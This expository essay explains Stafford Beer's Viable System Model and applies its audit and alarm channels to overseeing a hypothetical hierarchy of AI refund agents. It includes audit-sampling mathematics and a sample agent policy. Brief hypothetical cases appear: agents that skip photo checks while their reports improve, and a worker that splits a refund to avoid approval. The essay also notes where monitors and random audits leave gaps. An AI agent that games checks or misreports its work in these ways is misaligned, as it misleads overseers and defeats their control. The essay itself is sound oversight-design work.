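# Sporadic audits and alarm channels in Stafford Beer's Viable System Model

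## The Viable System Model and the place of audits and alarms in it

The Viable System Model describes the five functions an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant and theorist, developed it over about thirty years and applied it to organisations as small as a bakery and as large as a national government. In the model, the parts that do the work run themselves within limits set by policy, and there are two channels for checking on them. The sporadic audit is an occasional, detailed inspection of the work itself. The alarm channel carries a signal of trouble to higher levels without passing through the routine reports. Managers used inspections and alarms long before Beer, but he added a theory of why an organisation needs them and where they have to connect. People who oversee large numbers of AI agents now face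 the same problem Beer started from, which is that far more happens below them than they can read.

### Beer and his question

Beer's field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) dates the start of his work to his time in the army. He had studied philosophy and then psychology, and from the autumn of 1947 he spent a year running an experimental unit of 180 young soldiers. None could read, and a psychiatrist had graded them all as psychopathological personalities. Twenty of the men changed every fortnight. They kept order in the barrack room by terror and violence, but the unit did what the army wants of a unit, and visitors found it extraordinary as a single organic whole.

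Something about the unit stayed the same even as its members kept changing. Beer began to suspect that the same regularities held for a person, a group and the larger body the group belonged to. He still had this suspicion when he moved into the steel industry, where by the age of 23 he was controlling production at a steelworks. He came to ask what makes a system viable, which the dictionary defines as "capable of independent existence".

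His answer went through several versions. A mathematical one, from around 1960, proved too hard for most readers. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer described the same structure in the language of the nervous system. He derived it again from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), and turned it into a workbook with charts to photocopy in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985). A second edition of *Brain* (1981) added five chapters on Chile, the site of his largest application. Some critics saw the nervous system as a loose analogy. Beer replied that a brain and a firm share a structure that can be stated formally and then tested on further cases. The testing is the weak point, since his own cases were all paid consultancy and he admitted that nobody had kept a systematic archive of applications.

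### Variety

Beer measured complexity by variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. In *Brain*, he used light bulbs to show how fast variety grows. Five bulbs, each on or off, make 32 patterns, and forty make more than a million million. A manager can reduce variety just as quickly, because each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities. About forty questions are enough to identify one pattern among the million million.

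The model rests on the Law of Requisite Variety, formulated by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. If twelve different things can go wrong in a system, and each leads to a different result when the controller gives the same response, a controller with only one response faces twelve possible results. With two responses it can reduce them to six at best, with four to three, and it needs twelve to hold the system to a single result. In general, the number of results cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Beer's short version of the law was that only variety can absorb variety. When people told him this was a truism, he asked why managers constantly acted as if it were false.

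A manager with too little variety can reduce what comes in, which Beer called attenuation, or multiply the effect of what goes out, which he called amplification. Replacing a thousand figures with their average is attenuation. Beer's example of an amplifier, in the recorded seminar *The Viable System Model* (which shares its title with the 1989 paper), was the rule of driving on the left, because one short sentence regulates every driver in the country. Neither remedy helps much when few responses are available. Beer pointed out that psychiatry had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the extra names did little to help manage the illness. Similarly, an overseer who can recognise fifty kinds of fault in a machine, but can only switch it off or leave it running, gains little from telling the faults apart.

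### The five systems in a school

In the seminar, Beer built the model one function at a time, asking at each step whether the functions so far were enough. His clearest example was a large school.

The classes are System One, the units that do what the school exists to do. Each teacher has to run a class more or less independently, because nobody outside the room could respond to everything thirty children do. But units that pursue their own goals get in one another's way. In a steelworks, one department wants ten tonnes of metal an hour and its supplier would rather send it all on Friday afternoon. In a school, several classes turn up at the same room. System Two is whatever damps these clashes, which in a school is the timetable. Teachers treat it as a service, for example by using it to find a colleague with a free period when they have to go to the dentist. Beer said he had never met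 a teacher who felt victimised by it.

System Three manages the current operations of all the units together. Someone in this role can see what no single teacher can, such as that two half-empty classes would cost less as one, and has the authority to merge them. The command channel connects System Three to the units, carrying instructions and resources down and accountability up.

Beer called Systems One to Three the "inside and now". System Four deals with the outside world and the future. A school needs someone to watch the town's birth rate and coming changes to examinations. Without that, it may end up like the buggy-whip maker in one of Beer's favourite stories, who improves his leather and cuts his costs but cannot understand why he is making a loss, because he has not noticed the motor car. System Five sets policy and defines the school's identity. It also keeps Three and Four in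 balance, since today's lessons and the school's future compete for the same money and attention.

The systems' numbers make more sense as labels for kinds of work than as ranks, and the head of a small school may do three of these kinds of work in one morning. Beer told the seminar that he never intended a hierarchy, although he had written of a "five-tier hierarchy" in *Brain*. He also granted that a different scheme might have given him a number other than five.

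### Recursion and the black box

Each unit contains the whole structure again. A class has its own work, its own rules about whose turn it is, and a teacher who watches the whole room. The school is itself one unit of a larger education system. Beer called this repetition recursion, and stated as a theorem that every viable system contains viable systems and sits inside another. He applied the idea even at low levels, telling the seminar that in a Lancashire weaving shed, System Four might be the boss, who has a bath once a month and gets a good idea. Anyone who has learned to ask who coordinates and who audits at one level can ask the same questions at every other.

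Managers who tried to keep all the levels in view at once would face more detail than they could handle. To prevent this, Beer had them treat each part as a black box, judging it by what it does without knowing its inner workings. To a head teacher, a class is a black box. In the 1985 workbook, Beer told readers who were charting a corporation to treat its divisions as black boxes and to leave the management inside each division for a separate chart one level down. An audit opens a black box, but the smaller parts inside it remain black boxes. An inspector who sits at the back of a lesson sees what the teacher and the children do, but not the workings of the teacher's mind.

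### Why instructions and reports are not enough

No head teacher could write instructions detailed enough for every lesson, as Ashby's law would require, and trying to do so would destroy the freedom that lets teachers cope.

The same law applies to reports on their way up. Beer reckoned in *Brain* that explaining an hour's work in full takes another hour, so explaining it to ten colleagues, two at a time, takes five hours. A manager who can spare only ten minutes has two minutes for each pair and must compress the detail thirty to one. This also assumes goodwill, but Beer thought that even the most innocent people are deliberately poor communicators now and then, for political reasons.

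Thin reports can leave out important information. Beer's deeper objection was that routine reporting depends on a standard. Each unit holds a model of normal performance and reports departures from it, so it may not notice an event for which the model has no category. His answer is the sporadic audit, in which System Three occasionally has someone look at the work directly and in detail, bypassing the unit's own account of it. He described this as a kind of internal audit, though one that need not concern money or take place in an office.

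The alarm channel, which Beer called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, guards against the loss of news about single events. It signals that something is going badly (or unusually well) without analysing why, much as a safety cut-out stops a plant when a pressure passes its limit. If the unit does not correct the fault in time, the signal goes to higher levels by a separate path. On the ordinary path it would go to System Three, which reports upward on how well the whole is holding together. Beer expected a single event to be lost there, because System Three would absorb it while keeping the balance, and the people above would read that the balance was fine.

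An exchange in the seminar shows how one concern, safety, spreads over several channels. Beer agreed that safety rules come down the command channel and that safety checks belong to the audit. He then insisted that safety also involves System Two, because it is no use sending a worker without a hard hat into a department where rocks may drop on him. Nobody mentioned the alarm channel, which would be used to tell those higher up that rocks were falling and that the department had not stopped them.

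### How the audit channel got its name

Beer described the audit channel before it was called "Three Star". In *Brain*, he modelled it on the parasympathetic nerves, which among other things slow the heart, and gave it two jobs. The first was to monitor the units continuously for strain, such as dangerous levels of overtime or unstable inspection, so that System Three could damp activity down. The second was the internal audit, which System Three starts when it needs information that routine reports cannot supply. The chapters that explain this do not use the term "Three Star". They are from the second edition, but Beer wrote in its preface that he had made additions rather than alterations, so the 1972 text very probably lacked the term too.

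In *The Heart of Enterprise*, Beer counted the channel among six vertical components that hold the organisation together. His first axiom of management equates their combined variety with that of the units. When he later reprinted the book's rules in a glossary, he gave the number of components but did not name them.

The name Three Star was in print by 1985 at the latest, when Beer used it in *Diagnosing the System*. He counted the channel among the six and defined it as sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations, with audit as a typical case. This definition leaves out the constant watch for strain. The channel has no number of its own, which fits its position, since System Three orders the audits and gives them its authority. Beer also warned that System Two and Three Star were the parts of the model people were most likely to misread.

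### An agent hierarchy with round numbers

An agent hierarchy consists of AI agents that direct other AI agents, with people at or near the top. In an invented example, a human team oversees 10 lead agents. Each lead directs 10 supervisor agents and each supervisor directs 10 worker agents, which makes 100 supervisors and 1,000 workers. Each worker makes 200 decisions a day, for a total of 200,000. The people can read 400 of these, or 0.2 per cent.

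| Level | Agents | Worker decisions a day under (or by) each | Human readings a day available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 10 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Supervisor | 100 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Worker | 1,000 | 200 | 0.4 |

In Beer's terms, the units are the ten leads, each with everything beneath it, and the people do the work of Systems Three, Four and Five. One level down, each lead acts as System Three for its own ten supervisors. This mapping stays within what Beer intended, since he explicitly included inanimate systems such as computer networks. It fits least well at the lowest level, where a worker agent that someone starts for a single task and then deletes hardly has an independent existence.

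Even if the people only needed to know whether each decision was right or wrong, they would have 200,000 yes-or-no questions to answer each day and could answer 400. They could follow two workers through a whole day and see nothing of the other 998, or they could check one decision from each of 400 workers. Or they could rely on reports, which would have to condense the 200,000 decisions into 400 lines, a reduction of 500 to one. If supervisors and leads shared that work evenly, each supervisor would condense 2,000 decisions into about 90 lines, and each lead would condense the roughly 900 lines it received into 40. At both steps, the agents under oversight would choose what to leave out.

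## Setting policy and deciding what units may do alone

An inspector at the back of a classroom can describe the lesson, but cannot call anything in it a fault without knowing what the lesson was for and what the teacher was free to choose. Alarms depend on policy too, since somebody has to decide how bad things must get before they count as trouble. Anyone who wants to build Beer's two channels therefore has to write the policy first. (Who has the right to write it is a separate dispute.)

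### The command channel

Policy reaches the units through the command channel. In an introductory slide presentation on the model, Trevor Hilder (1995) describes this channel as carrying corporate and legal requirements, a bargain over resources, and accountability.

The requirements are not negotiable. In the seminar, Beer called them the "red line". When someone in the audience offered railway signals, alongside the timetable, as an example of System Two, he disagreed, because a signal is an order and a driver who ignores it will crash.

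In the resource bargain, the managers of a unit agree to do only some of the things they could do, and get a share of the money, staff and facilities in return. Jon Walker applied the model to a British co-operative called Suma. *The VSM Guide* (Walker, 2020) describes a one-sided version of this bargain, in which departments receive their money in a yearly budget round and then carry on with few guidelines. A department's productivity could collapse and nobody might know for months. Walker proposes giving each department a short mission statement and some performance targets, and letting it keep its resources for as long as it can show that it is meeting them.

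Walker also wanted both sides to agree beforehand on what would end a unit's independence. In his example, a unit loses its autonomy and a trouble-shooter comes in if productivity falls to 85 per cent of the usual level and does not improve for ten days. The delay lets the manager find out whether the unit can recover alone.

Both ideas need changes before they fit AI agents. In the running example, a worker agent makes 2,000 decisions in ten days, so a grace period for agents should probably be measured in decisions rather than days. Bargaining with an agent is also less informative. A human manager given an impossible target will usually object, and System Three learns something about the work from the objection. An agent may accept the target without objecting, so its overseers would have to test whether the budget is enough to meet the target before they put the agent to work.

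### How much to leave to the unit

Beer's rule was that higher levels should restrict a unit's variety only as far as the identity of the whole requires. In *World in Torment*, Beer (1992) used this rule to define autonomy as the most discretion a part can have without threatening the integrity of the whole. In the 1989 paper, he warned that a company that leaves a subsidiary with too much variety is likely to face a takeover bid from it.

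Beer leaned towards freedom for units because the centre cannot plan for everything they will face, just as no head teacher can script every lesson. He thought even a well-meant plan from above could get in the way. He blamed the Soviet collapse on central planners who ignored this. He thought the United Nations had the opposite problem, because its member states claimed more autonomy than the organisation could absorb. These are broad verdicts on events with many causes, and he supported them with argument rather than measurement.

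Some critics thought the word autonomy was misleading here. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes a review in which the systems theorist Peter Checkland objected that the units Beer "would dearly like to call autonomous" get only as much freedom as cohesion permits. That is a fair description of the rule, and Beer himself called freedom a computable function of a system's purpose. But managers cannot apply the rule until somebody has stated the purpose, and if the statement is vague, they can defend almost any restriction as necessary to hold the organisation together.

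Beer had a simpler test for single decisions. Each should be made at the most junior level that can make it satisfactorily, and the question to ask about the people there is "Have they got the information?" If they haven't, the decision moves up. He added that in practice decisions also move up for bogus reasons, such as a manager wanting someone else to take the blame.

Suppose the worker agents in the running example handle refund requests for an online shop. A worker that has the order, the delivery record and the customer's photograph can decide whether a vase arrived broken. It does not have the reports of broken vases that 300 other customers sent this morning, so the decision to stop selling the vase belongs higher up. Overseers can sometimes move the information instead of the decision, for example by showing every worker a running count of faults by product. But having the information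 is not always enough. A worker might have all the information it needs to decide whether to delete a customer's account, and still should not make that decision, because nobody could undo a mistake. Overseers have to settle such cases by Beer's other rule, about threats to the whole.

Even a decision made at the right level may occasionally need overriding. Beer's example was breathing, which has to be automatic because nobody could follow a conversation while remembering to breathe. But a person who sees the bus coming overrides the normal rhythm with a great gulp of air and runs. Beer thought senior managers could intervene similarly if they had a good reason and could handle the consequences. He believed most trouble in industry came from managers who interfered with things they should have left alone or, more commonly, did not understand what their interference would do.

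### The First Axiom and the six channels

Leaving decisions to the units does not remove the need to hold them together. In the First Axiom of Management, Beer equated the total "horizontal" variety of the units with the total "vertical" variety of six channels. The words come from his diagrams, where each unit and its surroundings lie side by side and the links between the units and System Three run up and down the page. With *n* units, the axiom is:

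H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆

Each H is the variety that one unit brings into the organisation, and each C is the variety that one channel absorbs. Beer's 1985 workbook identifies all six channels. Two of them make up the command channel, which is why people miscount. In the seminar, Beer said there were six lines but could find only five because he had forgotten System Two.

| Channel | In a school | Among refund agents |
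|---|---|---|
| Overlaps between the units' surroundings | Two classes share the same families | Two workers deal with the same customer |
| Links between the units' operations | Pupils move up from one class to the next | One worker's notes go to another |
| Commands that are mandatory | Fire regulations | Forbidden actions |
| Resource bargain and accountability | A class budget and agreed results | A spending limit and daily totals |
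| System Two | The timetable | A shared queue, so that two workers do not take the same case |
| Sporadic audit | A visitor in the lesson | A person who reads a worker's full record |

The channels at the top of the table limit what units can do, even though no manager operates them. A steel-rolling shop that depends on the furnace next door, for example, cannot do whatever it likes, even if nobody gives it an order. Walker applied this idea to an invented case of three warehouses that needed to work together. He suggested drawing the delivery areas so that the warehouses do not compete, studying how goods move between them, scheduling deliveries jointly, and agreeing on targets and audits. He thought these measures would remove the need for orders from a general manager over all three, which would be the usual solution.

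The axiom also helps predict what happens when someone weakens a channel. Suppose the overseers of the refund agents stop their audits to save time. Customers still send the same mix of honest, mistaken and fraudulent requests, so the left side of the equation stays the same while one term on the right falls to zero. The overseers may try to compensate with commands. If they require human approval for one decision in a hundred, they will have 2,000 decisions a day to review, five times the 400 they can read. They will either approve most of them unread or write stricter rules, which will make the agents refuse some customers who deserve a refund.

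Or the overseers may add nothing and let the units drift. Some workers might begin to pay refunds without checking the photographs, because that closes cases faster. Their reports would show more closed cases, and nobody would compare the reports with the work.

In a sense the equation balances even then. Beer believed that varieties tend to equate whatever managers do, as water finds its level, sometimes in ugly ways such as through threats, guns or ignorance. This makes the axiom hard to refute, because any outcome can count as a balance. It is more useful as a checklist. Anyone about to cut a channel can go through the other five and ask which of them will take on its load.

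### A policy for one worker agent

The following invented policy is for one of the 1,000 refund workers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests on orders delivered in the last 60 days. Pay customers who qualify within one day, and give the others a reason. |
| Budget | Up to £4,000 in refunds a day. Permission to read orders and delivery records and to use the refund tool. |
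| Forbidden actions | Changing a customer's bank details. Altering or deleting any record, including its own. Starting other agents. Contacting customers about anything except their request. |
| Decisions needing approval | Refunds from £150 to £1,000 go to the supervisor agent. Refunds above £1,000, signs of organised fraud and cases the policy does not cover go to a person. |
| Records to keep | For every decision: the request, the evidence consulted, the rule applied, the amount and the time, in a store that the worker can add to but not change. |

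The forbidden actions are the agent's red lines, and they stay forbidden however good its results are. Where possible, the overseers should also withhold the permissions those actions need, so that the limit does not depend on the agent's obedience. The budget and the purpose are the two sides of the resource bargain, and the records make accountability possible. An auditor can check every line of this policy against what the agent did. If the policy only told the agent to "treat customers fairly and use good judgement", the auditor and the agent could disagree about every case.

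The approval limits have to allow for audits, which draw on the same 400 human readings. If people keep half of these for audits, 200 are left for approvals. Each worker can then send a person one case every five days, or one decision in 1,000. The £1,000 limit is therefore too low if more than about one request in 1,000 exceeds it. Fraud and unforeseen cases also use some of the 200 readings, so the share of requests above the limit has to be smaller still. Supervisor agents can handle more cases. If each worker refers two cases a day, its supervisor handles 20. But a supervisor's approval is also an agent's decision, so it needs auditing too.

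### Limits that are too tight or too loose

For forty years, Beer had watched large institutions alternate between centralising and decentralising, each time on the advice of new consultants. The breathing example suggests an alternative, since a body does not have one overall degree of centralisation. In the same way, the refund worker can have full discretion over broken vases and none over bank details.

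When the council laid tarmac on Walker's driveway, he saw workers held to limits that were too tight. Two workmen set wooden boards in the ground to mark the driveway's level. Later another crew arrived to lay the tarmac, with a tractor that did not fit between the boards, and smashed several of them. The men told him they had orders to use this tractor, and they laid the tarmac without the guides. They could not change the plan, and the man who could was miles away and did not know anything was wrong.

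Among people, tight control also shows up as stress. Hilder suggested comparing the variety that unit managers exert with that exerted by System Three, and cited British bank branch managers as an example of people who had lost much of their independence. Agents are unlikely to show stress, so their overseers would have to look for other signs, such as a growing queue of approvals, approvals that take a person two seconds each, or workers that apply a rule to cases it plainly does not fit.

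Loose limits are harder to notice, because for a while everything seems to run smoothly. Likely signs are that workers under different leads treat identical requests differently, spending moves into categories nobody planned, or auditors keep finding habits nobody authorised. Loose limits on method do little harm when the limits on results are firm. At Mondragon, a group of worker co-operatives in the Basque Country, Walker found that people could come in late after a carnival if they made up the work later in the week. The group watched daily and weekly figures for each business and sent a rescue squad to any that got into trouble.

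A more dangerous failure begins at the top. Senior people have usually been promoted for running operations well, and Beer thought they were uncomfortable as "demi-gods with no clear duties beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong below, they take over the kind of problem they understand and never return to their own work. The organisation can still react to events, but nobody is planning or setting policy. Beer compared such an organisation to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded and can do nothing else.

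Engineers who oversee agents are easily tempted in this way. When one agent fails, an engineer can become so absorbed in reading its record and rewriting its instructions that the repair takes all week, and nobody revises the policy for the other 999. The engineers can guard against this by agreeing when a repair must end and who looks after the policy in the meantime.

### Whether anyone can count variety

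Nobody knows how to fill in the numbers in the First Axiom, even though it looks like an equation. Hilder gives the example of a dimmer switch. A dimmer that turns smoothly has as many states as the observer can tell apart, so two people may count differently and both be right. The states of a refund request are far harder to count. There might be two (pay or refuse) or millions, depending on whether the customer's tone and history matter.

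Beer replied that managers do not need the count. Anyone can see that a production department of three men and a planning board lacks the requisite variety to run a whole steelworks. Hilder compared the problem to being pushed. A person has to push back just as hard to stay upright, but can do so without measuring the force.

Beer's reply works for large mismatches. Overseers can see without a theory of measurement that 400 readings cannot cover 200,000 decisions one by one. But the reply does not help them decide whether 400 readings are enough for a good audit programme or they need 600. It also does not help them decide how much System Two they must add to replace a lost audit, because the axiom adds together six channels that have no common unit. His workbook goes further, treating requisite variety as quantifiable and providing a chart for tabulating it.

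Hilder's comparison has the further weakness that it is enough only where a shortfall soon becomes visible. Someone who pushes back too weakly feels it at once and can correct it, but the overseers of the drifting refund workers would notice nothing wrong, because the reports looked better than before. In such cases, overseers need to count narrower things, such as how often an auditor would have decided a case differently, how often two workers disagree about the same request, and how many cases fall outside the policy. None of these measures variety, but a rise in any of them is a reason to review the limits.

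## Designing the sporadic audit

Overseers who want to learn how often an auditor would have decided a case differently need an auditor and rules for what the auditor reads and who hears about it. Beer's definition of System Three Star determines the kind of inspection they should use. For a given set of agents, they can use probability to work out how many cases the auditor should read and how far to trust the auditor.

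### What Beer asked for

The words "sporadic" and "high-variety" in Beer's definition mean that an inspector goes to the work itself, at irregular times, and takes in more detail than any report could hold. Liverpool John Moores University holds Beer's seminar in *The Falcondale Collection*, nine tapes of conversations at a Welsh hotel. In the seminar, Beer said that System Three would summon audits of finances, the management of people, or electric motors. Someone auditing the motors would test a few of them with a meter. Even a long list of motors that the maintenance department believes to be in order is still a report. In a safety check, the inspector looks at whether people are wearing hard hats, not at the record of hats issued.

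Beer usually called readings of his model more or less useful rather than correct, but he warned against wrong readings of System Two and Three Star. He thought they could leave the model unable to explain survival, and he told readers to design both systems in relation to the command channel. This makes sense for the audit because System Three needs the authority to act on what the auditor finds.

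The online guide *Viable System Model* lists the audit channel as "Monitoring", which may lead a designer to build a dashboard instead of an audit. The guide also accepts counting System Three and Three Star as one system, but a designer who merges them may leave the auditing to the same managers who set the targets.

### Reports, coordination and surveillance

Routine reports can involve a lot of sampling without becoming an audit. In Beer's scheme in *Brain*, computers in each division turn its output into performance figures, compare samples of these with the usual pattern using industrial quality control methods, and suppress anything that is not statistically significant. Beer said that in practice this picked up changes long before human observers did. But the filter works only on the figures it receives, so it would show an improvement when the refund workers skip the photographs.

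People can also manipulate the figures. When Beer worked in management at a large company, he heard the chairman ask the finance director what the balance sheet would show, and the director asked what the chairman wanted it to show.

Coordination has a different purpose. In another example from *Brain*, one division supplies a material to four others, and its productivity falls. System Two sends the new figure to all four at once so that they can change their plans. Without that figure, they might hear only that there is "a bit of trouble in the annealing", and would then build up private stocks and start bluffing one another. System Two's job ends once all four have the news. The supplying division's own managers are responsible for finding the cause, and if the managers in System Three doubt their account, they can send an auditor to the annealing shop.

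It is best to give coordination and auditing to different people. As a young production controller, Beer found that veteran steelworks managers accepted his schedules because they saw that somebody had to sort out the muddle. They would probably have been less welcoming if he had also inspected their furnaces.

Beer's case against constant inspection follows from his case against interference. In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, an earlier session of the seminar, he said that most things run themselves if people leave them alone. An inspector who sees every decision will disagree with some of them and say so. The unit learns to ask before deciding, so decisions move up to someone with less information. Eventually the unit can respond only in ways the inspector can keep up with. Walker reports that Beer considered managerial authority a crude solution that only looked easy in the short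 term.

Beer accepted continuous measurement. He wanted managers to watch a few sensitive figures in real time, and his early version of the audit channel included a constant watch for strain. But he objected to managers using what they saw of the work to run it.

Part of the argument for auditing only sporadically does not apply to AI agents. Reading a worker agent's records is unlikely to discourage it, and a second AI model could read all 200,000 decisions every day. Overseers may well want such a monitor, but it does not replace the audit. A monitor that looks for known faults and sends people a short list is a routine report with better coverage. If it can also block decisions, the workers can do only what it recognises as acceptable, which is the loss of variety that Beer warned about. Auditors should therefore read some of the decisions that the monitor did not flag.

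### What to inspect and how deeply

Beer claimed that someone who knew the model could find about half a dozen causes for concern within a day or so of meeting an organisation, including some that people had hidden. As a consultant, he would stay up until the early hours mapping the client's organisation onto the model. The next day he would say he couldn't understand how the organisation worked, and the managers would wonder who had leaked information. This is Beer's own account of his success, so it proves little. But the method is sensible because it directs the auditor to places where a function is missing or weak.

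Among the refund agents, one such place is just below £150, where refunds start to need a supervisor agent's approval. No other agent looks at a refund of £149. Auditors might also look at cases that one worker passed to another, and at the records used to calculate the daily totals.

It helps to compare the agents' records with evidence they did not write. Beer admired Julio María Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay, for keeping a private list of daily figures such as sales of bus tickets and milk. He learned from daily electricity use that people were going back to work, about nine months before the newspapers announced the recovery. An auditor of refund agents can use the payment system's log, the courier's records, and a call to the customer. If a worker's record shows a broken vase and the courier's shows a lost parcel, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy.

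A story from *Brain* best shows why an audit needs depth. A customer ordered a single sheet of metal slightly larger than the plant could make. The sales manager turned the order down, but the works manager was furious and insisted on taking it. His people tried at least a dozen times to make the sheet. After long delays and many excuses, senior managers investigated and asked what the sheet was for. The customer planned to cut it into small squares and stamp them into ashtrays, so somebody drove some offcuts over by car. The records of the order and of the plant's limits were both correct, so checking one against the other would not have revealed what the customer needed.

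An auditor who looks this deeply can look at only a few cases. If fully reconstructing one refund takes as long as 20 ordinary readings, the time spent on the 400 daily readings in the running example is enough for only 20 reconstructions. Clients often told Beer they wanted a cheap and effective system, which he called practically an oxymoron. A reasonable compromise is to check most cases line by line against the policy and reconstruct a few from the customer's first message to the payment.

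Auditors need surviving records to reconstruct what happened. Beer once proposed a team of organisational pathologists who would stand ready, like a lifeboat crew, to reach a failing organisation and try to save it, or promptly carry out a post-mortem if they could not. He had noticed how often people rewrote history afterwards. Auditors cannot question an agent that has been deleted at the end of its task, so overseers should keep its full record, including its instructions and the version of the model it ran on, for longer than the longest gap they expect between audits.

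### How many decisions to read

Suppose that a fraction *q* of all decisions is faulty and that an auditor picks decisions at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − q of being sound. The probability that *n* of them are all sound is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − q)ⁿ. The auditor therefore picks at least one faulty decision with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one decision in 1,000 is faulty in the running example, there are 200 faults a day. If people use all 400 of their readings for the audit, they have a 33 per cent chance of coming across at least one fault. They would need about 2,995 readings for a 95 per cent chance.

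| Random readings | Fault in 1 of 100 decisions | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 2,995 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

The size of the whole hierarchy hardly matters here. The same 400 readings would work nearly as well for two million decisions if the fault were equally common, so people who oversee very large hierarchies can check for common faults without a much larger sample.

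A fault that persists also gives the auditors more chances to catch it. At 400 readings a day, they reach 2,995 readings on the eighth day, by which time the workers have made about 1,500 faulty decisions. If half the readings go to approvals, as in the policy for the refund workers, they take 15 days, and the workers make about 3,000 faulty decisions in that time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fault; a shop can probably survive 3,000 refunds that are £5 too high, for example.

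Random sampling gives almost no protection against a single disastrous decision, because any particular decision has only a 0.2 per cent chance (400 in 200,000) of being read. Overseers do better if they can name in advance the kind of decision that could be disastrous. Suppose supervisor agents approve 100 refunds above £500 each day. People could read all 100 and choose the other 300 at random from the remaining decisions. They would then see every bad decision in the dangerous group, while the chance of reading any other decision would fall from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent. For disasters of a kind nobody named, overseers have to rely on withheld permissions and alarms.

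Overseers easily read too much into an audit that finds no faults. If one decision in 134 were faulty, a random sample of 400 would still miss every fault about 5 per cent of the time. Finding no faults in a day's sample is therefore compatible with almost 1,500 faulty decisions among that day's 200,000. The auditors should report that figure along with the result.

### Which decisions, and when

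In the workbook, Beer imagined a corporation with six divisions of six companies each, which would need 36 charts at the company level alone. To save effort, he let readers chart only a difficult division or a typical one. Auditors can likewise choose cases they already suspect or cases that represent the whole. They will find more faults per case among the suspected ones, but cannot learn from them how common faults are overall. They should pick the representative cases at random rather than by judging what is typical, because a unit that looks typical is usually one that has not attracted attention.

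They also have to decide whether to spread their readings out. Each supervisor agent and its ten workers form a team, and each of the 100 teams makes 2,000 decisions a day. Suppose all 200 of the day's faults are in one team, so that one in ten of its decisions is faulty.

| | 400 readings scattered over all teams | 100 readings in each of four random teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any fault | 33% | 4% |
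| Faults found when there are any | Usually one | About ten |
| Average number of faults found per day | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On average, the auditors find the same number of faults either way. Scattered readings give them a far better chance of finding at least one, but they then have only one bad refund and cannot tell whether it was an isolated mistake or a recurring one. With concentrated readings, they usually miss the faulty team. When they do include it, they have ten faulty decisions and 90 sound ones from the same workers, and can see, for example, that all the faults involve the same courier.

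Auditors who can act on a finding the same day can combine scattered and concentrated readings. They scatter 300 readings and keep 100 for any team in which a fault turns up. This gives them a 26 per cent chance of finding the faulty team, and if they find it, they can expect to find about ten more faults there. Some purely concentrated audits are still worth keeping, because some faults do not show in any single decision. For example, a worker that splits a £300 refund into three payments of £100 to avoid the supervisor leaves three records that each look fine.

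Timing should be random too. If auditors draw four of the 100 teams afresh each day, a team waits 25 days for an audit on average, and a team audited yesterday has the same 4 per cent chance today as any other. However, about one wait in 20 will last more than 75 days. Overseers may want to set a maximum, such as 50 days, but then a team that has gone 49 days without an audit can be sure of one the next day. The best compromise is probably a long maximum, with extra random visits before the limit is reached.

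### Who inspects and who hears the result

The auditor has to be independent of the unit's management. In the agent hierarchy, the people at the top therefore can't use a lead agent to audit its own supervisors for them, because the lead's own reports are also under audit. A lead can audit one level down for its own purposes, but the people need auditors who answer to them.

Independence also depends on who commissions the work. Beer had seen this in companies' operational research groups, which apply mathematics to management problems. A production manager who commissioned a study expected an answer about production and didn't want to hear about sales policy. Whoever had to justify the group's cost to the board disliked seeing it work on "nothing in particular" and pushed it towards assignments from department heads. An audit team can face the same pressure, especially after several months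 of finding little. System Three should control the team's budget and choice of cases.

The auditor reports the findings to System Three, which requested the audit. The unit should also hear them so that it can correct itself, and because Beer treated every line in his diagrams as a loop. But System Three should get the auditor's own words and the underlying records, not a version the unit has edited.

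Somebody must then act on the findings. When Beer was learning the steel business, he travelled with the firm's best salesman, Tom. The company had asked its salesmen to estimate each customer's reliability and future orders, and had enlarged the sales force by 20 per cent to give them time to do it. Tom filled in the forms on a beach near Hull and told Beer he was making the figures up. The company was storing the figures on punched cards that nobody knew how to use, and the salesmen had soon found this out. Beer later got the system working, but by then nobody believed in it. An auditor would have caught Tom in an afternoon, but if the company had left the auditor's report unused too, the salesmen would have learned to ignore audits as well.

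Beer defined information as "what changes us" and called everything else data. Before an audit starts, overseers can apply this definition by writing down what action each finding would lead to. For example, they might write that if the auditor would have decided more than one case in 50 differently, the team loses its right to approve refunds above £150 until someone has found the cause. Beer also tested whether a sentence in a mission statement was worth saying by negating it and asking whether anyone could argue for the opposite. The same test works on audit reports. With it, an auditor would cut "Staff should handle refunds with appropriate care" but keep "Team 41 approves refunds without opening the photographs".

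### Whether the audit deters

People may behave better because an audit could happen. Take a human clerk who can gain *g* by skipping a check. With probability *p*, an auditor reads the case, and the clerk then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty *L*. On average, skipping the check brings the clerk

(1 − p)g − pL

The clerk's expected gain from skipping a check is zero when the audit probability p equals g/(g + L), where g is the gain from an undetected skip and L is the penalty if caught. Above that probability, the clerk can expect to lose by cheating. If the gain is worth £10 and the penalty is £490, the threshold is 10/500, or 2 per cent. The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a skipped check. If they notice only half of the skipped checks, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

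In the running example, each decision has a 0.2 per cent chance of being audited, so to deter cheating the penalty would have to be more than 499 times the gain. For a gain of £10, that is nearly £5,000. A clerk who cheats regularly is more likely to be caught, since someone who cheats once a day for 250 days has a 39 per cent chance of at least one audit. Random audits therefore deter habitual cheating better than they deter a single large fraud.

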